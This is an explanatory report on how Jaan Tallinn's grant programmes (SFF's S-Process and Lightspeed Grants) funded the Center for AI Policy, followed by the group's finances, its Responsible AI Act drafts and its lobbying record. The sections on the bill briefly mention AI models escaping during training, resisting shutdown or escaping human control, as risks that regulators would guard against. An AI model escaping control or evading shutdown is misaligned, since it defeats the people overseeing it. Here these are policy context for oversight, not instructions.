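# Jaan Tallinn's funding of the Center for AI Policy, 2023–2024

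## Jaan Tallinn, his grant programmes and the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a small advocacy group in Washington that asked the US Congress for binding safety rules on the most advanced AI systems. Grant programmes funded largely by Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian technology investor, helped start it in 2023 and sustain it in 2024. It stopped most of its work in June 2025 for lack of money.

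Tallinn was a founding engineer of Skype, the internet calling service, and the file-sharing program Kazaa. SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN* (2023), a biography on a Singapore government site, also lists him as a co-founder of the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute, which both study threats to humanity's survival. He sat on the board of the Center for AI Safety, a separate organisation from CAIP. He was one of the first investors in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and that investment made him a billionaire, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). TIME magazine put him on its 2026 list of influential philanthropists for his long support of research on AI safety and other existential risks (Estonian World, *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list*).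 Despite his stake in Anthropic, he told the BBC in December 2026 that AI training should pause (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*).

Tallinn's money reached CAIP through grant programmes in which panels of evaluators do most of the choosing. How those panels work affects what can be inferred about a group from its grant.

### How a Survival and Flourishing Fund round works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs grant rounds and recommends to funders, chiefly Tallinn, which gifts to make. It calls its method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process", and it calls the people who evaluate applications Recommenders.

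Each Recommender begins by stating how much each additional dollar given to an applicant would be worth. They express this as a curve, because a group may urgently need its first $100,000 and have hardly any use for the next. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a Recommender in 2021 and 2024, writes in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* that in 2021 Recommenders could set only the value of the first dollar, the point where more money stopped being useful, and how much the line between them curved. Asking for $500,000 then made it easier to get the first $100,000. By 2024 Recommenders could draw the curve in segments and give high priority to the first $100,000 alone.

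An algorithm then takes $1,000 from each Recommender's budget in turn and gives it to whichever applicant ranks highest on that Recommender's curve, given what the applicant has already received from everyone. It repeats this until the budgets run out. The Recommenders look at the resulting table, vote on which disagreements to discuss, debate them, and change their curves, and the algorithm runs again. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), this loop continues until the end of the last meeting. The funder decides how far to defer to each Recommender, which in practice means how much money each one directs, and may adjust the final amounts.

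Here is an example with invented numbers. Two Recommenders, Ann and Bob, have $2,000 each. A policy group and a research lab have applied. The table shows what each successive $1,000 is worth to each Recommender, on an arbitrary scale.

| Money to the applicant | Ann: policy group | Ann: lab | Bob: policy group | Bob: lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $1,000 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Second $1,000 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
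| Third $1,000 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Fourth $1,000 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 7 |

Ann goes first and picks the policy group, because she values its first $1,000 at 8 and the lab's at 5. Bob picks the lab. Both applicants now have their first $1,000, so Ann compares the second $1,000 for each, which she values at 6 for the policy group and 4 for the lab. She picks the policy group again, and Bob picks the lab again. Each applicant gets $2,000, even though Bob thinks the policy group is worthless.

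Suppose Bob then persuades Ann to lower the value she puts on the policy group's second $1,000 from 6 to 3. She now uses her second turn to fund the lab, so the policy group gets $1,000 and the lab gets $3,000. The funder could get the same split by giving Ann $1,000 to direct and Bob $3,000, without changing anyone's mind.

SFF says it designed its process to favour projects that at least one Recommender is excited to fund, and it warns against reading the results as the group's average opinion. Recommenders also have little time. Zvi had well over 100 applications to evaluate, three or four meetings of three hours each, and about $1 million that depended on his own decisions. He read most applications once and looked at some of the links. He thought this favoured insiders, because the quickest evidence available was often a trusted person vouching for a project. An SFF grant is therefore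 decent evidence that somebody on the panel rated a group highly, but much weaker evidence that twelve people examined the group closely and agreed.

### Tracks, the mean Recommender and Speculation Grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) changed the process in 2024, the year it recommended that Tallinn give CAIP $288,000. It split its twelve Recommenders into three tracks, and its *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* explains their aims. The Main Track continued as before, with six Recommenders and an expected budget of $3 million to $10 million. The Freedom Track and the Fairness Track each had three Recommenders and an expected budget of $1 million to $3 million. Freedom covered free speech, privacy and other individual liberties, and the ability of self-governing territories to try out different rules for technology. Fairness covered monopoly power in AI,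 discrimination, and how far most of the world's people share in AI's benefits and in decisions about it. SFF reasoned that a panel looking for consensus may neglect such values because the political left or right tends to claim them.

Applicants could flag themselves for a track, but all three tracks considered every eligible application. A group did not need to be about freedom to get Freedom Track money. Zvi, who sat on that track, asked how heavily to weigh freedom and was told to give it some weight without excluding everything else. Few applicants had a strong freedom argument, so he still funded the causes he thought were best. He could discuss applications only with the other two people on his track. A Freedom Track recommendation for an AI policy group therefore looks more like a separate opinion from three more people than a finding that the group advances liberty.

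SFF also added a simulated participant, which it calls a synthetic mean Recommender, whose curves are the equally weighted average of all the real ones. In the invented example, the average is 4 for the policy group's first $1,000 and 4.5 for the lab's fourth $1,000, so the lab would get all $4,000 if the synthetic Recommender directed the whole sum. This counteracts the champion effect and gives Recommenders a reason to score applicants they don't plan to fund. The synthetic Recommender accounted for only $1.69 million of the $19.01 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). An applicant's total was the sum of what the three tracks and the synthetic Recommender recommended.

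Applicants needed a Speculation Grant, a quick advance that one person can approve before the round ends, to be guaranteed consideration. Zvi put the threshold at $10,000. Recommenders could consider applicants below it but did not have to, and he thought this filter improved the quality of the pool considerably.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls the people who approve these advances Speculators. In February 2025 there were about 40 of them, with around $20 million between them, all of it from Tallinn, according to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*. The advance counts toward the final grant, so SFF subtracts it from the amount recommended in the round. If the advance is larger than that amount, the group receives nothing more but keeps the full advance.

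Speculators have a reason to choose well, because the next round's Recommenders judge their grants and SFF refills their budgets accordingly. In SFF's example, a Speculator called Alice has $200,000 and advances $50,000 to an institute. By the Recommenders' curves, the $50,000 did as much good as $33,000 spent on the round's best use. Tallinn has decided to pay back three times the value of all such advances, measured that way, so Alice's budget gains $99,000. She then has $200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000, which she can only give away. If Alice is also a Recommender, SFF leaves out her own curves when it values her grant.

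### Lightspeed Grants

CAIP's earliest philanthropic money came from a different programme, Lightspeed Grants. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the web forum LessWrong, launched it in June 2023 with Tallinn as its primary funder. In the launch post, *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*, Habryka (2023) complained that grant applications were needlessly complicated and that answers could take months. He also described donors playing "donor-chicken", each waiting for another to fund a project first. Lightspeed invited requests for $5,000 to $5 million on a form meant to take an hour or two. It aimed to answer within 60 days, or within 14 for applicants who could explain their hurry. SFF's Speculators funded the faster grants from their existing budgets.

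About five evaluators judged the applications. They drew curves much as SFF's Recommenders do, but the software calculated the grants differently. It first worked out what each evaluator would fund if acting alone. Where several had backed the same dollar of the same project, it refunded the overlap. For example, if four evaluators each gave a project $1,000, the project kept $1,000 and each evaluator got $750 back. The refunds went to each evaluator's next choices, and the cycle repeated until almost nothing was left to refund.

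Lightspeed paid its grants in two tranches. Some recipients got their whole grant in either the first or the second, and many got part in each. The programme had announced a budget of $5 million but recommended $9.62 million in grants.

Lightspeed ran alongside SFF's round for the second half of 2023, with a separate set of evaluators. Tallinn was the largest funder of both, and both drew similar applicants. Lightspeed therefore set its amounts first, and SFF took them into account when setting its own, to avoid overfunding anyone who had applied to both. Lightcone called Lightspeed a kind of spinoff from SFF, and hoped it would create some competition over how Tallinn and other donors distribute their money.

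### How CAIP began

CAIP launched in the same month as Lightspeed. Jason Green-Lowe, later its executive director, recalled in a May 2025 appeal for donations on the Effective Altruism Forum that its first team was four volunteers with no political experience. Thomas Larsen, a former technical AI safety researcher, was its first head. Lightspeed and private donors provided the initial money. On its website, CAIP acknowledged seed funding "through an organization sponsored by Jaan Tallinn" and said that its support came mainly from individual donors, whom it did not name. It refused money from companies that design or build AI software or hardware, but it could still accept gifts from people who owned shares in such companies, as Tallinn did.

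Green-Lowe joined as legislative director to write CAIP's model legislation, a complete draft bill for Congress to adopt or borrow from. He had graduated from Harvard Law School in 2010 and worked as a product safety litigator, a compliance adviser to homeless shelters and a data scientist. CAIP made its first few professional hires in the winter of 2023, and much of the volunteer team left soon afterwards. Green-Lowe became executive director in 2024 while keeping his legislative work, and he also wrote the grant applications until October of that year. The staff reached its full size of ten only in January 2025. Green-Lowe wrote this account while asking for money, and a short-handed team makes modest results look better. However, his admission that the founders were political novices did not obviously help his appeal.

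The board named on CAIP's site included Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and David Krueger, a machine-learning professor. Both also appear on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)'s public list of Speculators, and the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists Soares as a Main Track Recommender for the 2025 round. Such overlaps are common in AI safety, which is a small field. SFF's announcement of the 2024 grants does not identify the Speculator behind any advance, and half of that round's Recommenders stayed anonymous, so the overlap is no evidence that either man steered money to CAIP. It does mean that CAIP was well connected to the people Tallinn trusts to give his money away.

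### What a 501(c)(4) can and cannot do

Most American charities hold a tax status called 501(c)(3). Their donors can deduct gifts from taxable income, and in return the law limits how much the charities may lobby and forbids them to back candidates for office. CAIP, whose purpose was to ask Congress for particular laws, chose 501(c)(4) status, which let it lobby as its main activity and endorse candidates.

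Fundraising was harder for the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) because gifts to it were not tax-deductible, as it told visitors to its donations page. Giving $100,000 to a charity would cost a hypothetical donor $63,000 if she could deduct the whole gift from income taxed at 37 per cent. Giving the same sum to CAIP would cost her the full $100,000. A US private foundation owes a penalty tax if it pays for lobbying, and it takes on extra oversight duties when it gives to a group that isn't a charity. That leaves mostly wealthy individuals who care more about the cause than the deduction, plus the few institutions willing to do the paperwork, which fits CAIP's own description of its donors.

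By the spring of 2025, CAIP still hoped to raise large sums from five sources, but its tax status was an obstacle with two of them. Green-Lowe wrote that SFF had announced it would put limits on its grants to 501(c)(4) organisations. A private donor had pledged money to a 501(c)(3) partner organisation that CAIP was setting up, but the pledge was held up by indefinite delays at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency.

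## What the grant records show

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) appears only once in the grant tables that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) published for 2023 to 2025. In the second half of 2024, SFF recommended that Tallinn give CAIP $288,000 in unrestricted general support. The Main Track accounted for $185,000 of this, the Freedom Track for $64,000, the synthetic mean Recommender for $39,000 and the Fairness Track for none.

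The recipient was almost certainly CAIP. SFF gave the recipient's legal name as Center for AI Policy, Inc., which is also the name on the federal lobbying filings in ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc*. Those filings list Jakub Kraus, who was CAIP's chief operating officer, as the lobbyist.

### The 2024 recommendation in proportion

SFF's table lists $10,000 in brackets beside the $288,000. This was CAIP's Speculation Grant, an advance that guaranteed the Recommenders would consider CAIP's application. It counts toward the $288,000, leaving $278,000 to pay. Twenty other groups also had $10,000, the smallest advance in the table. Two of them, Longview Philanthropy and the Tarbell Fellowship, were recommended for more than $500,000 each, so the small advance is not evidence that anyone doubted CAIP.

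CAIP's share of the $19.01 million recommended in the round was about 1.5 per cent. SFF spread the money over 80 entries, and CAIP's was the 22nd largest, at about twice the median of $144,000. The largest, $1,621,000, went to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety. That was more than five times CAIP's amount and included $1,120,000 the fund had already received as an advance. The table compares CAIP with some other American groups that work on AI policy.

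| Group | Total | Main | Freedom | Synthetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $1,621,000 | $1,508,000 | $42,000 | $71,000 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | $518,000 | $388,000 | $66,000 | $64,000 |
| Center for AI Policy | $288,000 | $185,000 | $64,000 | $39,000 |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $183,000 | $32,000 | $113,000 | $38,000 |
| AI Policy Institute | $142,000 | $0 | $142,000 | $0 |

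The Fairness Track gave nothing to any of these groups, so its $0 for CAIP probably reflects the panel's priorities more than a judgement on CAIP. A Recommender can also run out of money before reaching a group they see some value in, so the $0 doesn't mean the panel thought CAIP worthless.

The split between the other two tracks is more informative, because different people sat on each. Unless Tallinn's final adjustments changed the result, at least one person on each panel preferred CAIP to other uses of the money. Only 21 of the 80 entries received money from both tracks. The two panels also supported CAIP about equally relative to their budgets, with CAIP getting 1.6 per cent of the money the Main Track recommended and 1.9 per cent of the money the Freedom Track recommended. The $39,000 from the synthetic Recommender adds less evidence, because SFF calculated it from the same people's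 curves.

Recommenders who object strongly to a grant can publicly disown it, and SFF then puts an asterisk beside the group's name. In 2024, the Charter Cities Institute had two asterisks and CAIP had none.

### What CAIP would have got from a bigger round

To help other donors find groups that could use more money, SFF also reran the allocation with an extra $5 million and then with an extra $10 million, as described in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024). SFF divided the extra money among the Recommenders according to how far Tallinn had chosen to defer to each. CAIP got $0 in the $5 million scenario and $90,000 in the $10 million scenario.

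CAIP's $0 may stand for an amount too small to publish. SFF published an amount only if it was at least $100,000 or at least 10 per cent of the group's basic funding request. The published amounts in the $5 million scenario add up to only about $2.9 million, so much of the money must have been in amounts below both thresholds.

The same rule puts a rough upper limit on CAIP's request. Its $90,000 was below $100,000, so it must have passed the other test, and CAIP's basic request was therefore no more than about $900,000. The $288,000 recommendation would then have met at least about 30 per cent of the request.

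An extra $10 million would have made the whole round 53 per cent bigger, but it would have raised CAIP's recommendation by only 31 per cent and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's by 18 per cent. The Recommenders' enthusiasm for CAIP therefore tapered off as the budget grew, but at the end of 2024 they still thought it could make good use of more than Tallinn was giving. CAIP's other expected donors turned it down a few months later.

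### The missing 2023 grant

CAIP's first money from Lightspeed is harder to trace. The Center for AI Policy introduced itself on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2023 and credited its initial funding to Lightspeed Grants and private donors. It gave no amounts, but said it was short of money and unsure how many people it could hire. The timing fits, since Lightspeed closed applications on July 6 and, in *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*, promised its slower answers by around the start of August.

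At Tallinn's request, the Survival and Flourishing Fund included Lightspeed's grants in its own table for 2023. The table doesn't list CAIP, but it does list a "Campaign for Responsible AI", with $250,000 for general support, all of it in Lightspeed's first tranche.

If CAIP is in the table at all, the Campaign for Responsible AI looks like the best candidate, and it may have been CAIP under an earlier name. CAIP later called its model legislation the Responsible AI Act, and $250,000 is a believable sum for a new advocacy group. Many other Lightspeed rows combine an applicant's surname with a project, as in "Elmore AI Moratorium Movement", but none uses the surname of Larsen, Green-Lowe or Kraus, the three people CAIP named as its team that August.

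But "responsible AI" is a common phrase, and CAIP was not the only would-be lobbying group asking Lightspeed for money. A proposal on the crowdfunding site Manifund describes a planned 501(c)(4) with teams in Sacramento and Washington. Its founder had not yet incorporated the group and had also applied to Lightspeed for a larger grant to cover the whole organisation. The $250,000 could have gone to that group or to another one.

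CAIP's grant could also be missing from the table. SFF says the table lists "most" of the final recommendations. Its only column for Lightspeed grants covers Tallinn's money, so a grant that Lightspeed made with another donor's money might not appear. CAIP's website acknowledged Tallinn only as the sponsor of the organisation that passed on the money, so another Lightspeed donor could still have funded the grant.

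No known document links CAIP to the Campaign for Responsible AI, so the amount CAIP received from Lightspeed in 2023 is unknown, and its total should not include the $250,000.

### Did Tallinn pay the 2024 grant?

SFF's tables list recommended grants, not payments, so they don't establish a minimum or maximum for what Tallinn gave any one group. SFF warns that some grants may not happen if Tallinn finds them too difficult or slow to arrange, and that others may be added later. Tallinn can also give more than the process recommends. In 2023, he gave $1 million to the Tegmark group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before the round had finished, and the eventual recommendation was only $223,000.

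In its 2024 announcement, the Survival and Flourishing Fund counted $3.99 million as already distributed through Speculation Grants and $15.02 million as still to come. By that accounting, CAIP had received its $10,000 but not yet the other $278,000.

The remaining $278,000 probably arrived. In his May 2025 appeal for donations, Green-Lowe wrote that CAIP had no guaranteed income on the way. He mentioned SFF only as a possible source of a new grant, which he expected to be paid in September or October at the earliest. If the $278,000 had still been outstanding, he would surely have counted it. If Tallinn had cancelled it, Green-Lowe would have had an obvious reason to say so in a long post about donors letting CAIP down. A commenter praised Tallinn for funding CAIP despite his early investment in Anthropic, but may only have seen SFF's list. This evidence is weaker than a bank record or a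 statement from CAIP that the money came in.

### CAIP's income and Tallinn's share of it

Impala, a website that compiles data on nonprofits, lists revenue of $673,200 and expenses of $301,500 from one CAIP tax return. The difference, $371,700, equals the net assets Impala lists for CAIP at the end of the period. CAIP must therefore have started the period with no net assets, so this was almost certainly its first return.

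Impala labels the figures "2024" and lists June 1 as the start of CAIP's financial year, but it doesn't give the exact dates the figures cover. They could run from June 2023 to May 2024. A US tax year lasts about twelve months at most, so a first return from a group that launched in June 2023 should end before SFF's 2024 round did. The $673,200 would then include whatever CAIP got from Lightspeed but not the $288,000.

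The return does not show how much of that revenue came from Tallinn. A 501(c)(4) need not disclose its donors to the public. *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, a Transformer article about a different group called Public First Action, criticizes this lack of disclosure. According to Impala, no single funder supplied half or more of CAIP's revenue. If so, Lightspeed gave less than $336,600. Without the return itself, Impala's claim is weak evidence, because it comes from an AI-written summary on a page that puts CAIP's headquarters in Washington in one place and Berkeley in another.

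For the following year there is no return to go on, but a rough estimate is possible. Green-Lowe put CAIP's minimum budget in May 2025 at $133,000 a month for ten people, or $13,300 per person. Suppose that CAIP had an average of six to ten staff at that cost over the eleven months from June 2024 to April 2025. It would have spent between $880,000 and $1.46 million. Over the same months its reserves fell by about $220,000, from roughly $370,000 to $150,000, and new donations had to cover the rest:

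- With six staff, CAIP needed about $660,000 in donations, and Tallinn's $288,000 would be 44 per cent of that.
- With ten staff, it needed about $1.24 million, and his share would be 23 per cent.

This assumes that the first return ended in May 2024 and that Tallinn paid the full grant by the following April. CAIP also tried offering lower salaries in 2024, which would lower its costs and raise his share. Still, it seems likely that Tallinn was one of CAIP's biggest donors that year and that most of its money came from other people. This fits Green-Lowe's recollection that several donors wrote six-figure cheques in 2024 after a single half-hour call.

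The $288,000 grant was nearly as much as CAIP spent in the whole period covered by its first return. By 2025, CAIP had grown enough that the same amount would cover just over two months of its spending.

### No entry in 2025

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's next round was much larger, with $34.33 million in recommendations. CAIP does not appear in the published table of grants or in the separate list of matching pledges, which are promises from Tallinn to add to whatever a group raises elsewhere.

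SFF continued to recommend grants to other AI policy groups. It recommended $1,635,000 for the AI Policy Institute, up from $142,000 the year before, and $572,000 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, up from $183,000. The amount for the Foundation for American Innovation rose from $518,000 to $777,000. The amount for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund fell by about half, to $772,000, but the fund remained one of the larger recipients.

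These figures can't show whether the Recommenders rejected CAIP. SFF does not publish a list of unsuccessful applicants, and CAIP stopped most of its work in June 2025, months before Green-Lowe expected any money from the round. CAIP may have applied and been turned down, withdrawn its application, or never applied.

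## What the Center for AI Policy did in Congress, and the case for funding it

In his May 2025 appeal for more funding for the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), Jason Green-Lowe argued that Congress is the only institution that both has the power to override companies worth billions and seldom reverses its own decisions. President Biden's executive order on AI, by contrast, lasted only until the next President cancelled it.

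Green-Lowe expected little from voluntary standards, because a single company that refused to sign or broke its word could release a dangerous system. He thought state laws were somewhat better, but that the federal government could override them or pressure state officials. After California's legislature passed SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of the largest AI models, members of Congress from California pressed Governor Gavin Newsom to reject it, and he vetoed it. Green-Lowe also thought companies could outspend the states. Meta spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, while the entire Civil Division of California's Department of Justice had $20 million.

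Few groups were free to ask Congress for binding rules, and even fewer wanted to. Green-Lowe knew of no other group that had a 501(c)(4)'s freedom to lobby, focused on Congress, publicly demanded mandatory rules for all American developers, and had a grassroots network. This claim is less impressive than it sounds, because a group that lists four of its own features is likely to be the only one with all of them. His more important point was that other groups, such as Americans for Responsible Innovation, concentrated on moderate bills that already had wide support. CAIP backed those bills too, but he thought they would pass eventually without much help from CAIP.

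CAIP did not ask for a ban or a pause on building superintelligence. Green-Lowe thought a global moratorium would protect people better than audits if governments could enforce one, but congressional staff met the idea with blank stares and the meeting soon ended. They invited CAIP back when it talked about mandatory audits. Green-Lowe told people who feared that American rules would let China take the lead that better security at data centres would slow the leak of American technology. He doubted that a few extra weeks of testing would decide the race.

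He didn't promise a law by any particular date. He wanted Congress to already have a plan it knew and advisers it trusted when a disaster or growing public pressure made it act. He thought advocates had missed such a chance in spring 2023, when warnings from prominent AI figures alarmed Congress and the AI safety movement had no concrete bill to offer.

Bad laws also last, which weakens the argument from durability. A good law can still do little if the people who carry it out don't believe in it. CAIP's bill relied heavily on a new agency, and the 2024 version let the President choose the agency's head with Senate approval.

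### The Responsible AI Act

CAIP wrote two editions of its model bill. It posted the first in March 2024 on a web page, Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), which linked the bill to one part of an action plan by the consultancy Gladstone AI. A month later it announced the bill to the press in Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024). The second edition followed in April 2025.

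The 2024 edition was a licensing scheme that sorted AI systems into tiers, as Zvi described in *RTFB*, his section-by-section review. Developers initially had no duties for systems that took fewer than 10^24 arithmetic operations to train. Above that line, they had to register their training plans and test each system every month. If a system scored 80 per cent on any of the specified benchmarks, training had to stop because the system now belonged in the next tier. That tier covered systems at or near the frontier and any others with a capability that could pose a major security risk. The new agency had a year to define an even more dangerous tier and 30 months to write the rules for deploying systems in it.

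Under the bill, a company building a frontier model would have needed four permits: one for its chips, one for the training run, one to hold the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and one to deploy it. A randomly chosen panel of three officials would have scored each application, normally within 60 days. The company could have appealed to a board and then to the courts. The panel would have asked, for example, how the company would stop the model escaping during training and whether it could shut the model down after release. Developers who let anyone download their weights can't shut a model down after release. Zvi thought their models would fail five of the eight tests for deployment, although officials would also have had to consider the benefits of openness. Makers of specialised tools, such as weather forecasting systems, could have used a form of less than two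 pages.

Under the bill, a developer who went ahead with training after the agency rejected its application risked 10 to 25 years in prison. In an emergency, the government could seize model weights or order a general moratorium. The President could declare an emergency for up to a year, and only Congress could extend it. A critic had said the emergency powers would last six months. Green-Lowe replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that they would lapse after two months unless the President approved them.

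Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Zvi was dismissive of that criticism and supported most of the bill's core ideas, but he thought the 10^24 threshold was too low and the officials had too much discretion. They could consider an applicant's reputation, which might help an administration reward its friends. A company might also spend heavily on a model without knowing what it had to do to get a permit.

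Green-Lowe wrote that the 2025 edition was more Republican-friendly, with more work for private auditors and less for the bureaucracy. By then, Republicans controlled the White House and both houses of Congress. According to the Center for AI Policy (2025), the new edition covered only the largest general-purpose systems and exempted developers who spent less than $1 billion on training. An independent auditor would have to confirm that a developer's safeguards were good enough to prevent a catastrophe. A new Frontier AI Administration would then review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit.

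| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Systems in tiers, with the first duties at 10^24 operations | General-purpose systems from developers who spend at least $1 billion on training |
| What a frontier developer needs | Permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment | A private audit and a deployment permit |
| Who inspects | Government panels with technical evaluators | Private auditors, whose work a government office reviews |
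| Who can sue | The government and private parties | The government, and groups with at least $1 billion in damage |

The rewritten bill therefore kept licensing. It gave private auditors much of the inspection work but left the final decision on deployment to the government. CAIP's summaries of the 2025 edition mention no permit for training. If the bill required none, the agency would have had less power to stop a dangerous system before it was finished, and would have had to rely on emergency powers if something went wrong in the laboratory.

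Some AI companies already hired outside evaluators, but Green-Lowe thought these evaluators had little bargaining power. Companies often gave them an early version of a model and too little time. If a developer needed a satisfactory audit before releasing anything, its auditor could insist on proper access. An auditor might still go easy on the company that pays it, which is why the government review matters. CAIP wanted the new office to have special hiring powers so it could recruit people who could spot a bad audit.

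The 2025 edition applied joint and several liability to harm that several parties cause together. If a company's model, another firm's plug-in and a reckless user caused $2 billion of damage, and the plug-in firm had only $5 million, the victims could collect the rest from the AI company. The company therefore could not avoid liability by leaving the risky work to a partner with no money. The federal government could also sue over major security risks. Private victims could sue only as a group with at least $1 billion in tangible damage.

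The bill also covered hardware. A wholesaler that sold at least 100 specialised AI chips in one quarter would have to report the sales. The largest data centres would have to meet minimum security standards and check who their customers were. Green-Lowe pointed out that the government had no list of the country's data centres, so it would need months of preparation before it could enforce a pause. He wanted the government to be able to enforce one, though he wasn't asking it to do so.

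The emergency powers covered an AI system that was causing catastrophic harm or escaping human control, and the bill provided compensation for innocent parties. Green-Lowe argued that without rules written in advance, officials might hesitate too long, or panic and nationalise the whole industry.

CAIP does not seem to have found a sponsor for either edition of its model bill. *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a LessWrong post, quotes a Politico Pro report that the first edition had none when it came out. Green-Lowe didn't mention a sponsor in an appeal a year later, though having one would have been excellent evidence. CAIP's *Model Legislation* (2025), its page for the bill, called the proposals roughly the minimum needed to protect humanity and invited congressional offices to use any parts they liked, with or without crediting CAIP. For offices that wanted something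 smaller, CAIP had an action plan on whistleblowers, cybersecurity and safety planning.

### Lobbying, meetings and events

CAIP registered to lobby in November 2023. Legis1, a website that summarises federal lobbying disclosures, lists CAIP's lobbying expenses as $77,591 for the first quarter of 2025 and $74,165 for the second, a total of $151,756. CAIP ran out of money during that half-year.

The figures for earlier years are less certain because Legis1's running totals are inconsistent. Legis1 gives $483,720 up to the first quarter of 2025 and $531,720 up to the second, a rise of $48,000, but CAIP reported spending $74,165 in that quarter. Subtracting the 2025 spending from each total leaves between $380,000 and $406,000 for the last weeks of 2023 and all of 2024. On either total, CAIP's lobbying spending over its whole existence was about 2 per cent of Meta's in 2024.

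Lobbying, as the law defines it, was only part of CAIP's work. The definition mainly covers contacts with officials and the preparation for them, so it leaves out most op-eds, research and student organising. At its minimum budget of $133,000 a month, CAIP would have spent $399,000 a quarter, about five times what it reported for lobbying in early 2025.

Legis1 names three lobbyists: Green-Lowe and two professionals who had worked on Capitol Hill. Brian Waldrip had been legislative director to a Republican congressman, and Kate Forscey had been a technology adviser to the Democratic congresswoman Anna Eshoo.

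By May 2025, he had counted 406 meetings with congressional offices. He also wrote that CAIP met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter. Both can be true only if he meant a fairly small group, because 406 meetings over 23 months is about 53 a quarter, and Congress has 535 voting members, each with an office. CAIP probably met regularly with a few dozen important offices, which would be sensible for a small team, and met many others once or not at all.

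CAIP also held 20 events. CAIP's *AI safety policy solutions and thought leadership*, a dated list of its work, includes briefings for congressional staff on AI and education, music, and cybersecurity. Green-Lowe said the main purpose of these panels was to meet staff who would otherwise never have heard of CAIP. In February 2025, 14 university teams came to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI risks to staff, and Representative Bill Foster toured the exhibits for half an hour. CAIP then expanded its student network to 25 colleges and planned to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington that autumn, but it closed before it could do so.

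### What came of it

Meetings and events show only that CAIP was active. The best evidence of influence in Green-Lowe's appeal, and the hardest to check, is his claim that three congressional offices accepted CAIP's edits to their bills. Some of these edits would have given a safety office more power or protected its officials' financial independence. He described the members as senior and influential but wouldn't name them, saying that would seriously breach Washington norms. His reason is believable, but outsiders can't compare the drafts or judge whether the offices would have made the changes anyway.

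CAIP's endorsements are better documented. It publicly endorsed about a dozen bills, and its *Bill Endorsements* lists seven whose sponsors published its support. They include Senator Chuck Grassley's bill to protect AI whistleblowers and a bipartisan Senate bill on standards for outside assessments of AI systems. Green-Lowe's appeal mentions only three offices that quoted CAIP in press releases, but it adds that the House science committee linked to CAIP's endorsements of several bills, which may account for the difference. Readers can check both counts against the sponsors' press releases and the committee's website, but a published endorsement doesn't show that CAIP changed anyone's vote.

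Green-Lowe wrote that the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, which he called the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, would have provided $5 million to develop ways for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA to check who their customers are. The danger was that a terrorist could use AI to design a biological weapon and then order the parts by post. According to Green-Lowe, CAIP was the only organisation on the bill's list of endorsers, a claim that still needs to be checked against the sponsor's and committee's records. If he was right, CAIP did something useful that no other group had done. But he also called the bill relatively uncontroversial, so other groups may have thought it didn't need their help.

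CAIP endorsed two candidates in the 2024 elections, Representative Tom Kean Jr. of New Jersey and Caroline Gleich, who was running for the Senate in Utah. It chose them based on their answers to a questionnaire and announced the endorsements on October 30, six days before the vote (Center for AI Policy, 2024). Gleich lost, but Kean won and in December wrote to the heads of major AI companies about their voluntary safety commitments. Green-Lowe thought the letter echoed some of the questionnaire's language.

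In his announcement, *Kean Urges AI Companies to Tackle Security Risks Amid Rising Threats* (Office of Rep. Tom Kean, Jr., 2024), Kean confirms that he sent the letters and attributes them to security lapses at the companies. CAIP may have given him some of the wording. He may also have answered the questionnaire because he already cared about the subject. Comparing the two texts could test the claim about wording, but it couldn't show who influenced whom.

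Several offices also invited CAIP to suggest AI safety measures for the annual defence and spending bills for 2026, which Congress more or less has to pass. CAIP submitted fifteen proposals, but it ran out of money while it was still following up. Green-Lowe didn't name the offices or describe the proposals. If he described the invitations correctly, they are better evidence of trust than a first meeting, which almost any group can get. There is no evidence that any of the fifteen proposals became law.

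None of the bills that CAIP edited passed. Its final newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*, named eight bills it had endorsed that were still not law in mid-2025. One was the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which Senator Mitt Romney and three colleagues introduced in December 2024, shortly before he retired. It would have set up an office in the Commerce Department to review AI safety. CAIP strongly supported the bill, although Green-Lowe noted that it dealt only with misuse involving weapons of mass destruction and ignored the risk that an AI system might itself be misaligned with human values.

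Green-Lowe replied that almost nothing passed in the 118th Congress (2023–2024). In November 2024, CAIP organised a letter from twelve organisations urging congressional leaders to pass AI bills before the session ended. According to CAIP's *Coalition Urges Congress to Pass Responsible AI Legislation Before Year End* (2024), the bills already had bipartisan support and had cleared committees in both chambers. Green-Lowe's reply therefore has some merit, since a group of ten people can hardly be blamed for bills that stalled after that point.

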